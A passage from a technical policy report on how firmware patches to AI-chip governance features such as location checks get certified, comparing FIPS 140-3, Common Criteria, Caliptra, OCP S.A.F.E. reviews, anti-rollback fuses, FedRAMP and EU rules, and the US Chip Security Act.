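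An owner who starts updating on the day of release does better on both measures. If certification takes at least 30 days, the whole fleet has the new firmware by the time the certificate arrives, and the shares return to 67% and 33%. Each chip also gets its fix after 15 days on average, compared with 45 or 75 for the owner who waits for the certificate. However, the owner who updates immediately runs uncertified firmware for a period after every release.

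### How many submissions this would create

Suppose five vendors each have four product lines with certified governance features and issue a security release for each line every 90 days. They would make about 80 submissions a year.

The CMVP completed about 265 FIPS 140-3 certifications a year on average between spring 2024 and July 2026. Eighty more a year would be an increase of about 30%. The comparison is imperfect because security fixes can go through the lighter CVE route, whose volume the CMVP does not publish. If each fix spent three months in a laboratory, laboratories would have about 20 fixes at any time, compared with the 226 modules they had in late November. At $2,500 per CVE submission, the NIST fees would total $200,000 a year for all five vendors.

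The added load would affect the EU scheme much more. It had issued about 112 certificates in total by October 2026, roughly a year and a half after its first. Eighty re-evaluations a year would at least double its work.

Vendors could reduce the number of submissions by using the same security firmware in several products. Nvidia already does this to some extent. Its root of trust has the same version number, 01.04.0055, in the B300's August release and in the *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*. If each vendor in the illustration had one shared root of trust, and certification covered only that part, submissions would fall from 80 to 20. This reduction would depend on keeping the governance features inside the shared part.

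### Why governance features may need faster patches

A chip's owner is the likely victim of an ordinary security flaw and wants it fixed, but may benefit from a flaw in a licence check. An owner who wants to evade the check can learn what to try from a public bulletin and choose not to install the fix. Owners may also be able to return to an earlier version. For example, Nvidia's change log includes instructions for what to do after downgrading the B300's server management firmware. A governance feature would need anti-rollback protection or a verifier that rejects old versions.

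An owner also starts with access that other attackers have to obtain. Exploiting the TPM timing flaw disclosed in 2026 requires privileged access to the chip's command interface, which is a serious obstacle for an outsider but not for the computer's owner. The owner also has easy physical access to the chip.

This makes ordinary severity ratings misleading. AMD's May bulletin includes a flaw that lets someone with physical access read or overwrite debugging registers. AMD rates it 5.3 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs physical access, but the same flaw might be critical for a governance feature. A vendor that used the ordinary rating could lose the EUCC's express permission to deploy an urgent governance fix during re-evaluation.

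A late patch may also fail to undo the damage. Once an owner has copied a chip's attestation key, new firmware cannot make the key secret again. The verifier has to stop trusting that key, and if it does not know which chips are affected, it may have to reject a whole production batch. Owners who did nothing wrong would then lose the use of their chips or need replacements.

### The case for tamper evidence and modest assurance

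Ansari argues that governance hardware should reveal tampering but need not be impossible to break. Nuclear inspectors similarly try to detect cheating in time to respond. CNAS also suggests that tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine them. On this view, a regulator could accept an older certificate or a lower level of assurance because it could also draw on other evidence, such as power use, cloud billing records and the register of who bought each chip.

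Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so breaking a handful would not be a disaster. If an attack took a specialist one working day per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 40 specialists about a year. That would deter most smugglers, but not the $1 billion clandestine project that Petrie treats as the main threat.

The argument is convincing for attacks that require opening the chip, because they are slow and leave marks an inspector can look for. It is much weaker for firmware flaws, because an owner could exploit one on every chip in a data centre overnight without breaking any seals. If the flaw exposed the signing key, the owner could also make the attestations look normal.

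How much assurance a chip needs also depends on who owns it. A large cloud company that wants to keep its export licence has good reasons to install patches and little reason to attack its own chips, so modest assurance may be enough. A buyer of smuggled chips has the opposite incentives and is unlikely to admit inspectors. For that buyer, a regulator would need either software flaws patched within days, whether or not the patch was certified, or a way to disable the chip until its owner installed the patch.

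## Designing chips and evaluations so that patches need less recertification

Chip vendors can reduce the work of recertifying patches in four main ways. They can keep the certified functions in a small core that rarely changes, have a laboratory evaluate their patching process in advance, pay an independent company to review each release, or build chips that report their firmware version so that outsiders can refuse old ones. None of these gives a patch a certificate on the day of its release. The small core saves the most laboratory work, but only for patches outside it, and a location check that runs outside the core is not certified at all. For governance features, it is probably most practical to have each patch reviewed quickly and independently before release and certified afterwards, with outside servers refusing unpatched chips in the meantime.

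### Certified cores in the US programme

A vendor can draw the FIPS 140-3 boundary around one part of a chip, which NIST calls a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. Qualcomm (2022) describes an example, the Secure Processing Unit, in a security policy under the older FIPS 140-2. This self-contained security module is inside the Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3, a chip for portable computers. If Qualcomm changes firmware elsewhere on the chip, the module's code stays the same.

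The vendor can also move a certified core into a new chip through the CMVP's Port Sub Chip route. According to NIST, the laboratory then has to:

- confirm that the core has no security-relevant changes
- run the full regression tests on the manufactured chip
- have the algorithms retested if the vendor has recompiled the core's circuit design for a different part, unless the original tests used a simulator and the design is the same
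- check the new chip's interfaces, configuration management and guidance documents
- check the new chip's physical security against the Level 1 requirements

If the core contains its own source of randomness, the vendor first needs a separate certificate for that source in the new chip. The core does not have to meet guidance issued since its original validation, which can save a lot of work. But the new certificate keeps the old expiry date, so if a core were certified in November 2026 and moved to another chip in November 2029, its new certificate would last only two years.

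Some companies sell certified cores to other chipmakers. Rambus offers a root of trust with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, the RT-660, and advertises that it will significantly shorten customers' certification. Each new chip still needs its own paperwork. The laboratory atsec lists two certificates from April 2026 for AMD's security coprocessor, one for the processors code-named Strix 1 and Krackan 1 and one for Strix Halo. The list does not show which route AMD used.

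This reuse helps with new chips more than with patches. A flaw in the core affects every certificate based on that core, and each would presumably need its own submission. A routine update to the surrounding firmware might also need an NSRL submission, even though the core is unchanged. This is because, for a core in a new chip, NIST requires the certificate to list the version of that firmware, where applicable, even if the firmware has no security role.

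### Composite evaluation

When a vendor builds a certified product on top of another, as Thales did with its Java Card platform on an Infineon chip, the composite evaluation has three main steps:

1. A laboratory evaluates the underlying chip and summarises its results for later evaluators, including the conditions that software on the chip must meet.
2. The software vendor writes its code to meet those conditions.
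3. A laboratory checks that the vendor has done so and attacks the combined product, without repeating the evaluation of the chip.

A location check could be the upper layer of such a product, with the chip's root of trust underneath. To certify a fix to the location check, the laboratory would re-evaluate that layer and how it uses the root of trust, but the certificate for the root of trust would not change.

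The saving disappears when the flaw is in the lower layer, because it may affect every product built on that layer. Errors can also occur where the two layers meet, as probably happened with the smart card built on Atmel's library. Evaluators of a composite product are supposed to catch such errors by checking the software against the chip's guidance, so a laboratory re-evaluating even a small patch needs to repeat that check.

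### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs. It began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, and the CHIPS Alliance now maintains its code. Engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft contributed to the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. The core should occupy less than one square millimetre of a large chip. It measures the firmware the chip loads, stores the measurements and signs attestations. It leaves updates and recovery to other parts of the chip or server, so a vendor can change most of an accelerator's firmware without touching the core.

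The project intends vendors to use its code without modification, so a careful review could benefit several competing chipmakers. Anyone can inspect the code, unlike the library behind ROCA. However, a fault in it would affect all the chipmakers using it, and their revalidations could reach the laboratories at the same time.

Caliptra does not come with a certificate. According to its specification, the chip vendor is responsible for certification, and the root of trust needs it only as part of a product that must be certified. In a presentation, CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes Caliptra as "CMVP capable", which refers to its design, not to a completed validation. According to the same presentation, the project can issue its own CVE identifiers. This could be useful because, under the narrower reading of the CMVP's rules, a fix qualifies for the fast route only if the flaw has a CVE entry.

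The project's threat model is less suited to governance features. It covers attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but not attacks that open the chip's package. An owner with thousands of accelerators can sacrifice a few to such attacks. However, the specification asks vendors to protect the chip's most important secret so that reading it destroys the chip. That may be enough for a location check, because an owner who destroys a chip to copy its identity no longer has that chip to move. This protection depends on each vendor's physical design, which the shared code cannot guarantee.

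### Where to put a governance feature

If the location check runs outside the certified core, the vendor can patch it immediately, but no laboratory has tested it. Buyers may still trust it more than they should because the chip's certificate covers something else. A laboratory can test the check if it runs inside the core, but then every fix changes certified code, and the core has to change as often as its least stable feature. Nvidia's root of trust changed between May and August 2026 even though it had no governance features that would need their own patches.

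The best compromise is for the core to contain only the part that the owner must not control. For a location check, the chip only has to sign a random challenge with a protected key. A server can measure the response time, calculate the maximum distance and decide whether that location is allowed. Caliptra already signs random challenges to prove that an attestation is recent. If a location check used the same function, its operators could change the permitted regions or add servers without updating any chips.

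Firmware outside the core would still carry the challenge to the core and the answer back. A fault there could delay the answer and make the chip seem farther away than it is. It could not make the chip seem closer unless it exposed the key or let the owner predict the challenge, so most firmware faults would cause false alarms rather than let a smuggled chip pass.

Usage limits are harder to divide this way. The counting has to happen on the chip, and the definition of an operation may change with each generation of hardware. A licence check falls in between. The code that verifies a licence's signature can stay unchanged for years, but the code that slows down an unlicensed chip has to work with the chip's power and performance controls, which vendors update often.

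### Evaluating the patch process in advance

Common Criteria has optional requirements, called flaw remediation (ALC_FLR), for how vendors deal with flaws after release. They come in three levels, each including the one before.

| Level | What the vendor must have |
|---|---|
| ALC_FLR.1 | Procedures for tracking flaws, correcting them and informing users |
| ALC_FLR.2 | A way for users to report flaws, and safeguards against corrections that cause new ones |
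| ALC_FLR.3 | Procedures for responding promptly and automatically sending corrections to registered users |

These requirements are not part of any standard EAL package, so they apply only if a vendor adds them. Even the highest level covers the vendor's procedures, not the mechanism by which a chip accepts or rejects new firmware. Evaluators consider that mechanism under other requirements if the vendor includes it in the security target.

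ISO/IEC TS 9569, a technical specification from 2023, combines the two. The laboratory evaluates both during the original certification, as in the EU's certified patch process. The specification does not require the laboratory to test later patches, and each certification scheme decides how much credit to give for the earlier work. The EU scheme gives credit by letting some fixes reach customers during re-evaluation.

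Caliptra's startup code is a good example of a mechanism that a laboratory could examine in advance. Before running new firmware, it:

1. compares the vendor's public keys with a fingerprint stored permanently in the chip
2. checks that the vendor has not revoked the key used to sign the firmware
3. verifies the vendor's signature and the owner's signature
4. compares each part of the firmware with the fingerprint in the signed package
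5. checks that the firmware is not older than the chip allows

If the laboratory has confirmed that these checks work, it does not need to examine them again for every patch. The vendor also knows beforehand which documents and test results to submit. This could save days or weeks of preparation when a flaw is found, although no public measurements of the time saved exist.

A valid signature proves that the vendor released the patch and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the patch works. The flawed STMicroelectronics TPM firmware would have passed a signature check, as would the Infineon libraries in ROCA and EUCLEAK. A signature does give some indirect assurance, since a vendor that has tested its patches thoroughly in the past will probably do so again, but much less than testing the patch would.

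A certification body could strengthen this assurance by having the vendor rerun the laboratory's original tests on every patch and submit the signed results. These tests would show whether the patch had broken anything the laboratory had checked, but they would be unlikely to reveal a new kind of flaw, since nobody would have written a test for it. For governance features such as location checks, the vendor's customers may prefer a weak check, so a certification body has less reason to assume that commercial pressure will make the vendor fix flaws properly.

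### Independent review of each release

The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.), published in 2023, is a lighter way to have someone other than the vendor examine a patch. It covers the firmware in processors, GPUs, network controllers, storage and other data-centre devices, according to *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*. The vendor pays a project-approved security company to do the review.

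Three employees of one such company, NCC Group, describe the process in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025). The reviewer starts with a threat model, which describes the attacks that matter for the device, and then examines the design documents and source code. The vendor receives a confidential report, fixes the problems and asks for a retest. If the vendor wants to claim S.A.F.E. endorsement, it has the reviewer write a short public report on that combination of product and firmware. For the next release, the vendor provides the changes to the architecture, documentation and source code, and the reviewer concentrates on those.

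The vendor chooses among three scopes, each of which includes the previous one.

| Scope | Main subject | Examples of what the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that could compromise one component | Command handling, communications and use of cryptography |
| 2 | Interactions between components | Boundaries between parts that should not fully trust each other |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attacks | Signal leaks, and faults caused by electrical or electromagnetic interference |

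Scope 3 is the most relevant scope for a chip whose owner may attack it. IOActive, another approved reviewer, recommends it in *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) for roots of trust, security processors and the parts of a chip that store long-term secrets. IOActive would ideally examine the circuit design as well as test the finished hardware. In a recent review, Kondziela and colleagues disturbed a device's main chip to bypass the check on its startup firmware, and showed within a short time that such attacks were plausible.

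Caliptra received one of the early published S.A.F.E. reviews. NCC Group (2023) assigned two consultants for a total of 30 person-days. They examined the permanent startup code, the first updatable code and the main firmware. In the week of 9 October 2023, they checked the fixes for everything they had reported and found one new problem, which the Caliptra team had also fixed by 13 October. NCC Group published the short report on GitHub.

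The new problem is a good reason to review patches independently, whether or not one of the fixes caused it. The one-week turnaround is also encouraging, since the repaired STMicroelectronics firmware needed roughly two months to get its EU certificate. If a vendor released firmware every 90 days and each review took seven days, the newest firmware would have a completed review 92% of the time. But Caliptra is unusually small, its reviewers already knew the code, and its developers responded quickly. Reviewing all the firmware in an AI server would take much longer.

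A published report does not mean a product is secure. The programme has no pass or fail result, and a report can list problems the vendor has not fixed. The vendor decides whether to publish anything, so a missing report could mean that a review went badly or never happened. The reviewer's main protection is that it can refuse to issue a report if the vendor has not provided enough information to examine everything in scope.

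Companies involved in the programme use stronger language. Microsoft describes the reviewer's signed statement as covering the quality of the component, and Keysight, a reviewer, tells vendors that their products will become "approved". Buyers would do better to read the scope and the list of open problems than to rely on these descriptions. A related set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., could make the results easier to interpret. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* proposes that reviewers check a device against these requirements, so that a report confirms compliance and not just that a review took place.

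For governance features, the threat model matters even more than the scope. The Caliptra specification lists S.A.F.E.'s two project leads, Bryan Kelly and Jeff Andersen, as contributors from Microsoft and Google. Both companies buy and operate large numbers of AI chips, so a programme led by people from them will naturally concentrate on protecting chip owners and their customers from outsiders. A regulator would have to insist that the threat model also treat the owner as a possible attacker.

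The short reports are digitally signed and machine-readable. According to Keysight, the programme is replacing JSON, a common text format, with CBOR, which is more compact and easier to check at scale. If the reports identify firmware by its cryptographic fingerprint, a server could automatically compare a chip's attestation with a reviewer's signed report and reject firmware that nobody has reviewed. This would provide some independent evidence within days, but it would not satisfy the CMVP or the EUCC, which require work by an accredited laboratory.

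### Minimum versions and anti-rollback

With attestation, a server can reject any chip whose firmware is below a minimum version. Caliptra supports this with a security version number, which the vendor includes in each signed firmware package. The vendor raises the number when older firmware has become unsafe, and can leave it unchanged for ordinary updates.

The chip also stores its own minimum in fuses, which are tiny switches that it can set but never reset. If the firmware's number is lower than the minimum, the chip refuses to start that firmware, even if the vendor's signature is valid. Caliptra's attestation certificates include both numbers, so a server can tell which firmware is running and which older versions the chip would still accept. The accepted older versions matter because an owner could install a patch before a location check and return to the old version afterwards.

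Some chips may not enforce a minimum firmware version. CHIPS Alliance lists a separate fuse that switches the check off, for vendors that prefer to control firmware versions elsewhere in the server. The fuse's state affects the chip's attested measurements, so a server that checks them properly can reject a chip with the protection switched off.

Caliptra also helps with stolen attestation keys. It derives its main firmware's key partly from a fingerprint of that firmware, and the firmware cannot access the secrets needed to derive other versions' keys. If a flaw exposes the key, the patched version will have a different one, and the server can stop trusting the old key without rejecting the chip. This works only for keys that depend on the firmware. An attacker who extracts the chip's permanent secret can calculate its later keys too, and no update can replace that secret.

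A chip can sometimes change firmware without restarting, which gives a dishonest owner another way to use flawed firmware undetected. Suppose version B has a flaw, but versions A and C do not. The owner could move from A to B, exploit the flaw and install C before the next check. Caliptra keeps a cumulative record to expose this. Each new version changes a stored value that firmware cannot reset, and a log lets the server reconstruct the sequence. The record starts again after a full restart, so an owner could still run B, switch the chip off and start it with C. Raising the minimum version in the fuses prevents this because the chip can then no longer start B.

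A serious drawback of anti-rollback is that it can leave the owner of a certified product with no certified version to run. Suppose version 3.0 is certified and has security number 7. The vendor releases version 3.1 with a fix and security number 8, and sends it to a laboratory. An owner can install 3.1 but leave the minimum in the fuses at 7, and can then go back to 3.0 if 3.1 causes crashes. Once the minimum is 8, the chip will never run 3.0 again. If the laboratory then finds a fault in 3.1, the owner has to wait for 3.2.

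The vendor could repackage the 3.0 code with security number 8, but this would bring back the original flaw. The new package would also differ from the one the laboratory tested, so the vendor would still need to bring it under the certificate. In the US programme, returning to the old version may be pointless even if the minimum security number has not been raised, because the CMVP normally removes that version from the certificate once it has validated the fix.

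A minimum firmware version set on a server is easier to correct than one set in fuses, because the server's operator can lower it again. For a location check, it makes sense to raise the server's minimum first and set the fuses after certification. Until then, the old firmware is of little use to the owner because the server will reject its answers. This order is riskier for a usage limit or an offline licence check. An owner could run the old firmware between connections to the server and do a lot of unrecorded work, so the minimum in the fuses may have to rise earlier.

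Owners also have some control over these updates, because Caliptra's design requires firmware to carry the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, and a chip can permanently store a fingerprint of the owner's keys. Cloud companies have good reason to want this, because it stops anyone installing firmware without their approval. But it also lets an owner refuse a patch to a governance feature. Outsiders then have to rely on the server to reject the chip, or on a licence that expires.

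The number of fuses is also limited, though this is unlikely to be the main constraint. Caliptra must be able to count to at least 64, and its designers expect vendors to raise the minimum sparingly. A vendor that raised it every 90 days would use up 64 steps in almost 16 years, well beyond the useful life of an AI chip. Raising it every two weeks would use them up in about two and a half years.

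### One location-check patch under each approach

Suppose an accelerator has to sign a 256-bit random challenge from a location server. Because of a programming error, it signs only the first 16 bits, so there are only 65,536 possible answers. If the owner can make the chip sign 100 challenges a second, they can collect every answer in 11 minutes. The owner then copies the answers to an ordinary computer near the server and ships the accelerator abroad. The fix changes a few lines of code so that the chip signs the whole challenge.

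| Approach | What needs retesting | What remains uncertain on release day |
|---|---|---|
| Location check outside the certified core | Nothing, since no certificate covers it | Whether the fix works |
| Location check inside a FIPS 140-3 core | Affected assertions and the CVE regression set, if the fix qualifies for that route | Whether the fix works, and whether the tests cover location at all |
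| Location check as the upper layer of a composite product | The location check and its use of the core, but not the core itself | Whether the fix works |
| Patch process evaluated in advance | The fix, but not the unchanged update mechanism | Whether the fix works |
| S.A.F.E. review | The changed code and its effect on the threat model | Anything outside the chosen scope |
| Minimum firmware version | Nothing, but the server needs the new measurements | Whether the fix works |

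FIPS 140-3 tests would probably not have caught this error, because the algorithm tests check whether signatures are correct, and the accelerator produces a valid signature that covers too little data. A Common Criteria laboratory would be more likely to find it if the security target listed the owner as an attacker. A S.A.F.E. reviewer might find it by reading the code, provided the threat model included a dishonest owner.

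The approaches work better in combination. For example, the vendor could build the location check as the upper layer of a composite product and have its patch process evaluated at the start. When a fix is ready, the vendor sends the changes to a S.A.F.E. reviewer and to the laboratory on the same day. This example assumes that the review takes 7 days, owners take another 30 to update their chips, and certification takes 60 days from the day the changes are sent.

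| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The reviewer and the laboratory receive the fix |
| 7 | The reviewer signs a report and the vendor releases the fix |
| 37 | The server starts to reject the old firmware |
| 60 | The certification body issues the new certificate, and owners raise the minimum in the fuses |

On day 37 the stolen answers become useless, because the server stops accepting the key that the old firmware used to sign them. If owners waited for the certificate before they started updating, the server would have to keep accepting the old firmware until day 90 to avoid rejecting honest owners. The combined approach closes the gap 53 days earlier, even though certification takes just as long.

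It also means that many chips run uncertified firmware between days 7 and 60. If the laboratory finds a fault in the fix on day 50, most chips can still return to the previous version, but that would make the location check easy to fool again, so the vendor would normally do better to issue a second fix. Most of the remaining delay comes from the 30 days that owners have to update, which a regulator can shorten without changing the laboratory's work.

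## Rules for using patched hardware before it is recertified

US agencies and their cloud providers can generally install a security patch before the patched hardware is recertified, as long as they take responsibility for the risk. Under stricter EU law, an electronic signature device loses its certification if a known flaw is not fixed. As of early December 2026, the main US bill on AI chip security is close to passing, but the most detailed recent version would not require certification and would leave a chip running when its security feature fails. For AI chips, the most workable rule would probably set a minimum firmware version, give owners a short deadline to install it, and allow certification to come afterward.

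### Two federal duties that can conflict

Federal agencies must protect their data with validated cryptographic modules, and they must also patch their systems. According to FedRAMP (2025), the duty to patch comes from directives issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and from a separate federal standard, FIPS 200. If the only patched version of a module has no validation, an agency cannot fully comply with both requirements.

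NIST recommends patching first and revalidating afterwards, but this advice does not remove the duty to use validated modules. Vaughan (2024), in *The Brown M&M's of NIST 800-53*, quotes a stricter passage from NIST's website, under which agencies may no longer use a module once it has been revoked. The CMVP normally treats a vulnerable version as revoked once it has validated a CVE fix. The flawed version can therefore be the only one an agency may use until the fix is validated, and be forbidden immediately afterwards.

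NIST lets each organisation decide when to patch, which makes sense when that organisation bears the consequences of a bad decision. It works less well for cloud services, because the provider installs the patch but the agency's data is at risk.

### How FedRAMP treats patched modules

FedRAMP distinguishes two ways of keeping a module up to date. An update stream delivers the latest patches whether or not the CMVP has validated them, while a validated module stream delivers only validated versions. Under the 2025 policy, each provider assesses the risks, chooses one stream as its default and records the choice in its security plan.

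FedRAMP encourages update streams. If a module has a known flaw, the provider must promptly install any update that fixes it, if feasible, even if the new version is not validated. If no update is available, the provider must record a plan to deal with the flaw. FedRAMP accepts that a flawed but validated module can sometimes be the safer choice, for example when other protections already block the attack.

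FedRAMP also treats a patched version of a validated module more leniently than a module that has never been validated. A provider using a never-validated module must plan a move to a validated module or its update stream, and an independent assessor must examine the never-validated module comprehensively. FedRAMP also strongly prefers algorithms that have passed NIST's algorithm tests. Vendors can automate these tests for every release, so they can supply some evidence without waiting for a full review.

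Providers that use update streams must keep evidence that each new major version was submitted to the CMVP within six months of release. A vendor that releases a major version on 1 January 2027 would have until about 1 July to submit it. The CMVP could then take another three to six months or more, so customers could be running unvalidated code until the end of the year. The deadline applies only to major versions, so a vendor that numbers its security fixes as minor releases may not have to submit them separately.

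FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) replaces this policy with three shorter rules, none of which includes the six-month deadline. Services in Class D must use modules with active validations or update streams of those modules. Class C services should do so, and services in Classes A and B may. The rules already apply to new services on FedRAMP's newer certification route, 20x, and will apply to other services from January 2027, with a grace period for existing ones.

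In October 2026 FedRAMP added that an update stream does not cover new algorithms that have never been validated. A Class D provider therefore cannot rely on the update stream for a fix that switches to such an algorithm. The requirement for an *active* validation could also affect providers whose modules moved to historical status in September.

Three parties therefore share responsibility for the decision. The provider chooses the stream and installs the patches, the assessor checks the provider's records, and an agency official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This arrangement depends on providers reporting honestly, which most have good reason to do because they want to keep their government customers.

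### EU signature devices lose certification if a flaw stays open

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic identification and signatures, sets rules for qualified electronic signature creation devices. These devices, such as smart cards, protect a person's signing key. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and a person can make one only with a certified device.

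Article 30 of the consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, allows a device's certification to last up to five years, provided that the device is assessed for vulnerabilities every two years. If an assessment finds vulnerabilities and nobody fixes them, the certification "shall be cancelled". The EU added these requirements when it amended the regulation in 2024.

A device certified on 1 March 2027 would need assessments by March 2029 and March 2031. This schedule is much stricter than the EUCC's routine checks, which must cover only 4% of certificates a year. Article 30 also has no exception for residual flaws, so on a literal reading, a signature device could lose its certification over a flaw that would not affect an EUCC certificate.

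The rule sets no deadline for a remedy and does not define when a flaw counts as remedied. A vendor might argue that releasing a patch is enough, while a bank that relies on the signatures would want customers to have installed it. News of a cancellation can also arrive late, because a member state has up to a month to tell the Commission, which then has to update its public list.

A person who signs with a device after its certification is cancelled mainly loses the signature's automatic equivalence with a handwritten one. A court still cannot reject the signature as evidence solely because it is not qualified. Signatures made before the cancellation should keep their equivalence, because it depends on whether a qualified device created them, although the regulation does not directly address later cancellation.

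Article 30 also contains a possible model for certifying patched products. A certification body can use an alternative process while a standard security evaluation is under way, provided the process has comparable security levels and the body notifies the Commission. The article does not mention patches, but a similar provision for AI chips could let a regulator accept a quick independent review of a patch until the laboratory finished its evaluation.

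### AI chip legislation in December 2026

The US Chip Security Act would require location checks or other monitoring of advanced AI chips sent abroad, in order to detect smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and it may now become law as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last senator whose agreement was needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so its details may differ from earlier versions.

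Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a detailed version for the House defence bill on 28 June. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism", which could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
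- location checks that use a trusted server and secure software or firmware on the chip
- other methods that give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The table shows the latest dates that would apply if the amendment became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 27 September 2027 |
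| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of possible improvements | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce requires improvements based on that assessment | End of 2030 |

The amendment does not require anyone to certify a chip or its firmware. It uses "certifies" only for a company's own statement that it controls its chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) called for Commerce to "issue standards" for these mechanisms, which laboratories could have used for testing. Under the June version, Commerce could still require a laboratory evaluation, since it would decide which mechanisms were reliable enough. It would also have to study how easily owners could tamper with stronger mechanisms and how much large-scale tampering would cost them.

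The final rule "may include" a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but it would have to allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first. The chip would keep working, because the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any other feature that hinders the chip. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks, so many of those checks would probably run in software or firmware that vendors have to patch.

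Without a repair period, a faulty update that made the location check fail on 2% of 100,000 chips would result in Commerce receiving 2,000 reports of chips that had never moved. But if owners had 30 days to repair a silent chip, a smuggler could switch chips off, ship them abroad and have almost a month before anyone had to report them. Commerce could avoid both problems by requiring owners to report a silent chip within a day or two but giving them several weeks to install a patch.

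Other US measures deal mainly with who may buy or use the chips. Scott also approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. A Commerce rule in force since 19 November requires some overseas data centres to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to companies based in China (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

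### What vendors and critics say

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed the bill in March, calling on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warning that they could damage trust in American chips. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could build such features. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing.

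On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia has given no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a research centre's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell most countries apart.

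This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. A laboratory could help determine whether they can also resist an owner who wants to cheat. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, describes location verification as proven technology that needs no kill switches, backdoors or hardware changes. That is reasonable for cooperative customers, but their large-scale use of the checks is weak evidence of how well the checks would work against smugglers.

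Some critics consider the bill too weak. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could hide evidence before inspectors arrive, and that the deadlines are too long. Both criticisms also apply to the June version. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and to pass a licence check before connecting. That bill would need a clear rule on patches, because a failed check could stop a chip from working.

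### Three possible rules for AI chips

No US bill described here contains a complete rule for patched AI chips. The comparison in the rest of this section is analysis, based on three approaches that exist or have been proposed elsewhere:

- An exact-version rule would let a chip run only the firmware named in its certificate. The US duty to use validated modules works this way.
- A patch-process rule would let a vendor with a certified patch process release some fixes before recertification, as the EUCC does for critical flaws.
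- A minimum-version rule would require every chip to run a recent version by a set date and let certification follow. It would combine FedRAMP's approach to update streams with CNAS's proposal to block chips that have outdated firmware.

Suppose a flaw lets owners fake a chip's location. The vendor has a fix on day 0, certification takes 60 days, and owners need 30 days to update their chips.

| Rule | Owners may install the fix from | Owners must install it by | Certificate for the fix |
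|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Day 60 | Day 90, if the regulator allows 30 days | Before installation |
| Patch process, critical flaw | Day 0 | No date, unless the rule adds one | Day 60 |
| Patch process, other flaw | Day 60 | No date, unless the rule adds one | Before installation |
| Minimum version | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 |

### An exact-version rule

This rule is the easiest to check because the regulator publishes a list of certified versions and compares each chip's attestation with it. No owner has to install code that a laboratory has not evaluated.

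A vendor would respond by making fewer changes and saving up fixes to reduce certification costs. It would also draw the certified boundary as narrowly as possible, so it could change everything else freely. It might leave the location check outside the boundary, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose.

An owner who wanted to cheat would benefit most, because the law would forbid the fix for 60 days. During that time, the owner could exploit the flaw and truthfully claim to be running the required firmware. A regulator that knew about the flaw would be under pressure to grant an emergency exemption. If it granted exemptions regularly, it would be operating a minimum-version rule without written conditions.

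### A patch-process rule

A patch-process rule lets the vendor act on day 0, at least for critical flaws, which would give the vendor a strong reason to pay for the extra evaluation at the start. A chip rule could avoid the disputes over severity that the EUCC makes likely by treating every flaw that lets an owner defeat a governance feature as critical.

The main weakness of this approach is that it allows the vendor to release a patch but does not require anyone to install it. An honest data centre would probably update within weeks, but a smuggler would keep the flawed, still-certified version and point out that the rule sets conditions only for the vendor. The regulator would therefore have to add an update deadline, which would make this approach similar to a minimum-version rule.

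Certifying a vendor's patch process would still let a regulator punish the vendor without affecting chips that customers already have. If the vendor repeatedly released bad patches or exaggerated their urgency, the regulator could withdraw the vendor's permission to release patches early and leave the chip's certificate in place.

### A minimum-version rule

Under this rule, owners have to install the fix by day 30. From then on, a location server can reject older firmware and any answers or keys copied from it. An owner who refused to update would stand out because most others would have updated.

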